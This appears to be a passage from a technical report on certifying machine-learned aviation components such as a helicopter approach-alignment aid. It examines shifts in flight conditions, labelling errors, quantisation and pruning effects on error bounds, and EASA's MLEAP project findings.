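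To notice that the mix of flight conditions has shifted since the test, an operator has to count how often those conditions occur in service. For example, if 2% of approaches in the test were fast, an alarm could be set for seven or more fast approaches in 100. It would go off about 0.4% of the time if the true share were still 2%, and about 88% of the time if the share had risen to 10%. Counting in a few categories can reveal a shift but cannot rule one out, because the mix may have changed within a category.

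Demonstrating a limit for each bin gives some protection against changes in the mix of bins. If the developer has shown that p is at most 7.5% in every bin, no change in the mix can raise the overall rate above 7.5%, provided the rates within the bins stay the same.

The assumed frequencies matter in simulation as well. Durand and colleagues draw distances to the runway from half of a bell curve that ends at 4 nautical miles. Only about 18% of their points are more than 2 miles out, whereas an aircraft that flies the last 4 miles at constant speed spends half its time there. If all the failures are in the outer half and evenly spread, weighting the points by flight time raises the estimate from 0.58% to about 1.6% for the same network.

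The detector's developers also trained it on every airport that Xwing's cargo airline serves, 65 in all, plus alternates, and call this "healthy" overfitting. The choice is reasonable because the aircraft will keep returning to those runways. But good results on them are weak evidence of how the detector will perform at a new destination, so adding one to the route network changes the test conditions.

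The total variation formula assumes that the same input still leads to the same chance of error. This can fail for the alignment aid because wind isn't an input. A gusty winter could make forecasts worse even if the speeds, heights and headings were distributed exactly as in the test. The distance then has to cover the true movements as well as the inputs. Pai raises a similar concern about the sign detector, whose miss probability may drift with its inputs, and suggests considering how long the input distribution is likely to stay stable.

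Using the aid can also change the conditions. Suppose a developer tests the network on flights recorded without it. In service, the network forecasts that in ten seconds the helicopter will be 100 metres left of the centreline. The arrow points right, the pilots turn right, and ten seconds after the forecast the helicopter is on the centreline. The forecast was wrong by 100 metres because the guidance worked. The test therefore has to include flights with the arrow switched on, and the developer must decide whether the "true" position is where the helicopter went or where it would have gone without the correction.

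If the truth is taken to be where the helicopter actually went, it becomes known 10 seconds after each forecast, so the aircraft can record its own exceedances in service and report any rise in their rate.

### Wrong labels

A label is the value that the test treats as true. For the alignment network it is the recorded change in position over the next 10 seconds. Many labelling mistakes are harmless for safety because they make a good forecast look bad. The dangerous ones hide an exceedance. If λ is the share of outputs where this happens, then:

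p ≤ ExR + ε + λ

When the label error has a known maximum, the developer can lower the threshold in the test instead. If positions are accurate to 10 metres and the resulting label is at most 20 metres off, counting every measured error above τ − 20 metres will catch every true error above τ. This lowers the threshold by only about 5% when τ is 370 metres, but by half when τ is 40 metres.

The test can completely miss a constant error in the recorded position. If the satellite receiver places the helicopter 30 metres too far left throughout an approach, the recorded change in position is still correct because the error cancels between start and finish. But the aid adds the forecast change to the wrong present position, so the predicted point is 30 metres off, and so is the arrow. Detecting this error requires comparing the final predicted point with a more accurate, independent position measurement.

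Dalla Corte addresses label errors by using a group of expert labellers. This suits images better than recorded positions, but even with images it cannot remove mistakes that all the experts share. If labellers consistently mark the wrong line as the edge of a runway, the network learns the same mistake and the test counts its wrong answers as correct. Durand and colleagues gave their outside annotators precise instructions and checked a random sample from each batch.

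The random sample can also be used to bound λ. If the developer relabels 1,838 independent test outputs with a trusted method and finds no hidden exceedance, λ is at most 0.5% with 99.99% confidence. Under a 5% limit with a slack of 1 percentage point, the measured exceedance rate must then be at most 3.5%. Allowing another percentage point for unseen conditions lowers that maximum to 2.5%.

Developers are more likely to recheck the outputs that count against them. Suppose they review the 58 exceedances in the earlier set of 7,284 and find that 20 were labelling mistakes. The measured rate falls from 0.80% to 0.52%. But if 0.5% of the other 7,226 outputs are also exceedances, the review has missed about 36. In a fair review, reviewers check a random sample of all outputs without knowing which ones failed.

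### Moving the network to the aircraft

Developers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it for the hardware in the aircraft. Cima and colleagues warn that this conversion can change the outputs enough to invalidate guarantees about unseen data. One common change is quantisation, which replaces 32-bit decimal numbers with integers that need less memory and are faster to process. With b bits, evenly spaced steps have the size:

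step = (largest value − smallest value) / (2ᵇ − 1)

Eight bits divide a range into 255 steps. For a weight between −1 and 1, each step is about 0.008, so rounding changes the weight by at most 0.004. Eight-bit rounding would be much too coarse for some of the alignment network's inputs. A latitude range of 0.1° covers about 11,100 metres, so each step would be 44 metres. The helicopter moves only 12 to 16 metres between two samples, so on a north–south approach about three successive samples would often round to the same latitude.

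Some methods recalculate the range for every input. Static quantisation is faster because it fixes the range beforehand, using a representative data set. That set must not be the test set, because the developer would then have used the test data to build the network. Another method simulates the rounding during training so the network can adapt to it.

Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least, often with further training afterwards. Cima and colleagues describe an experiment that removed about 30% of the calculations from two image classifiers. One classifier's error rate fell from 6.75% to 6.60%, and the other's from 6.96% to 6.94%. These averages don't show whether the pruned networks made the same mistakes as the originals. A pruned network could be newly wrong on 2% of images and newly right on another 2%, leaving its error rate unchanged. If the new errors were all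 on images of night landings, the bound for the night bin would no longer hold.

The simplest solution is to run the acceptance test once, on the converted network. Durand and colleagues calculate their final performance figures this way. Dalla Corte checks the limits at the end of the learning process and then evaluates the network on the test set again after installation, when its performance may drop by no more than the generalisation margin already allows. If the developer uses the same test set to accept either version, the two versions count as two candidates, and the same slack needs 7% more samples.

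A developer can also transfer the old bound by running both versions on the same inputs. If their outputs differ by more than d metres on a share q of operational inputs, then:

p(converted, τ) ≤ p(original, τ − d) + q

Whenever the two outputs are within d metres of each other, the converted network's error can exceed τ only if the original's error exceeds τ − d. Comparing the outputs requires no labels, so the developer can use any recorded flights that resemble operational flights. But q is an estimate and needs its own upper bound from independent flights.

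Neither method covers faults elsewhere in the system. The surrounding software must use the right units, add each forecast to the right position and deliver it on time, so the developer also needs to test the complete aid on the aircraft's computer.

### From the MLEAP project to the latest proposals

EASA, the European aviation regulator, had already studied some of these assumptions through the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP), which it managed to find concrete ways of meeting its objectives for learned models. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the work from May 2022 to May 2024. The project ended with the *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024).

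In slides for the closing conference, EASA (2024) divides the work into data, generalisation and robustness. The data task concerned whether data sets are complete and representative, which the slides describe as often unaddressed, with few tools designed for it. The generalisation task included EASA's objective LM-14, under which the applicant uses the test set to verify a bound predicted earlier. The slides' summaries of the objectives give no rule for counting correlated samples or for reusing a test set.

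The project's data show why both the mix and the independent unit matter. One application turned air traffic controllers' speech into text and had to work with French and Chinese accents. Of the data sets in the slides, only Airbus's recordings included Chinese speakers. If a developer tested only on the public data sets and Chinese speakers made up 10% of speakers in operation, the error rate in service could be up to 10 percentage points higher than in the test. A data set for comparing voices contained 8,338 recordings of 400 speakers. The slack at δ = 0.0001 is 2.4 points if the recordings are independent and 11.1 points if only the speakers are.

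The two main recent proposals go further in some respects. Dalla Corte recommends analysing correlation over time but doesn't explain how to derive n from the result. Pai requires tests on correlated images, but his figure of 26,393 samples assumes independent images. At 12 images per sign, that many images could come from about 2,200 signs. If each sign counts as one observation, the slack at his δ of 0.001 rises from 1.2 to 4.2 points. This exceeds the 2.4-point gap between his test requirement and the largest tolerable miss rate.
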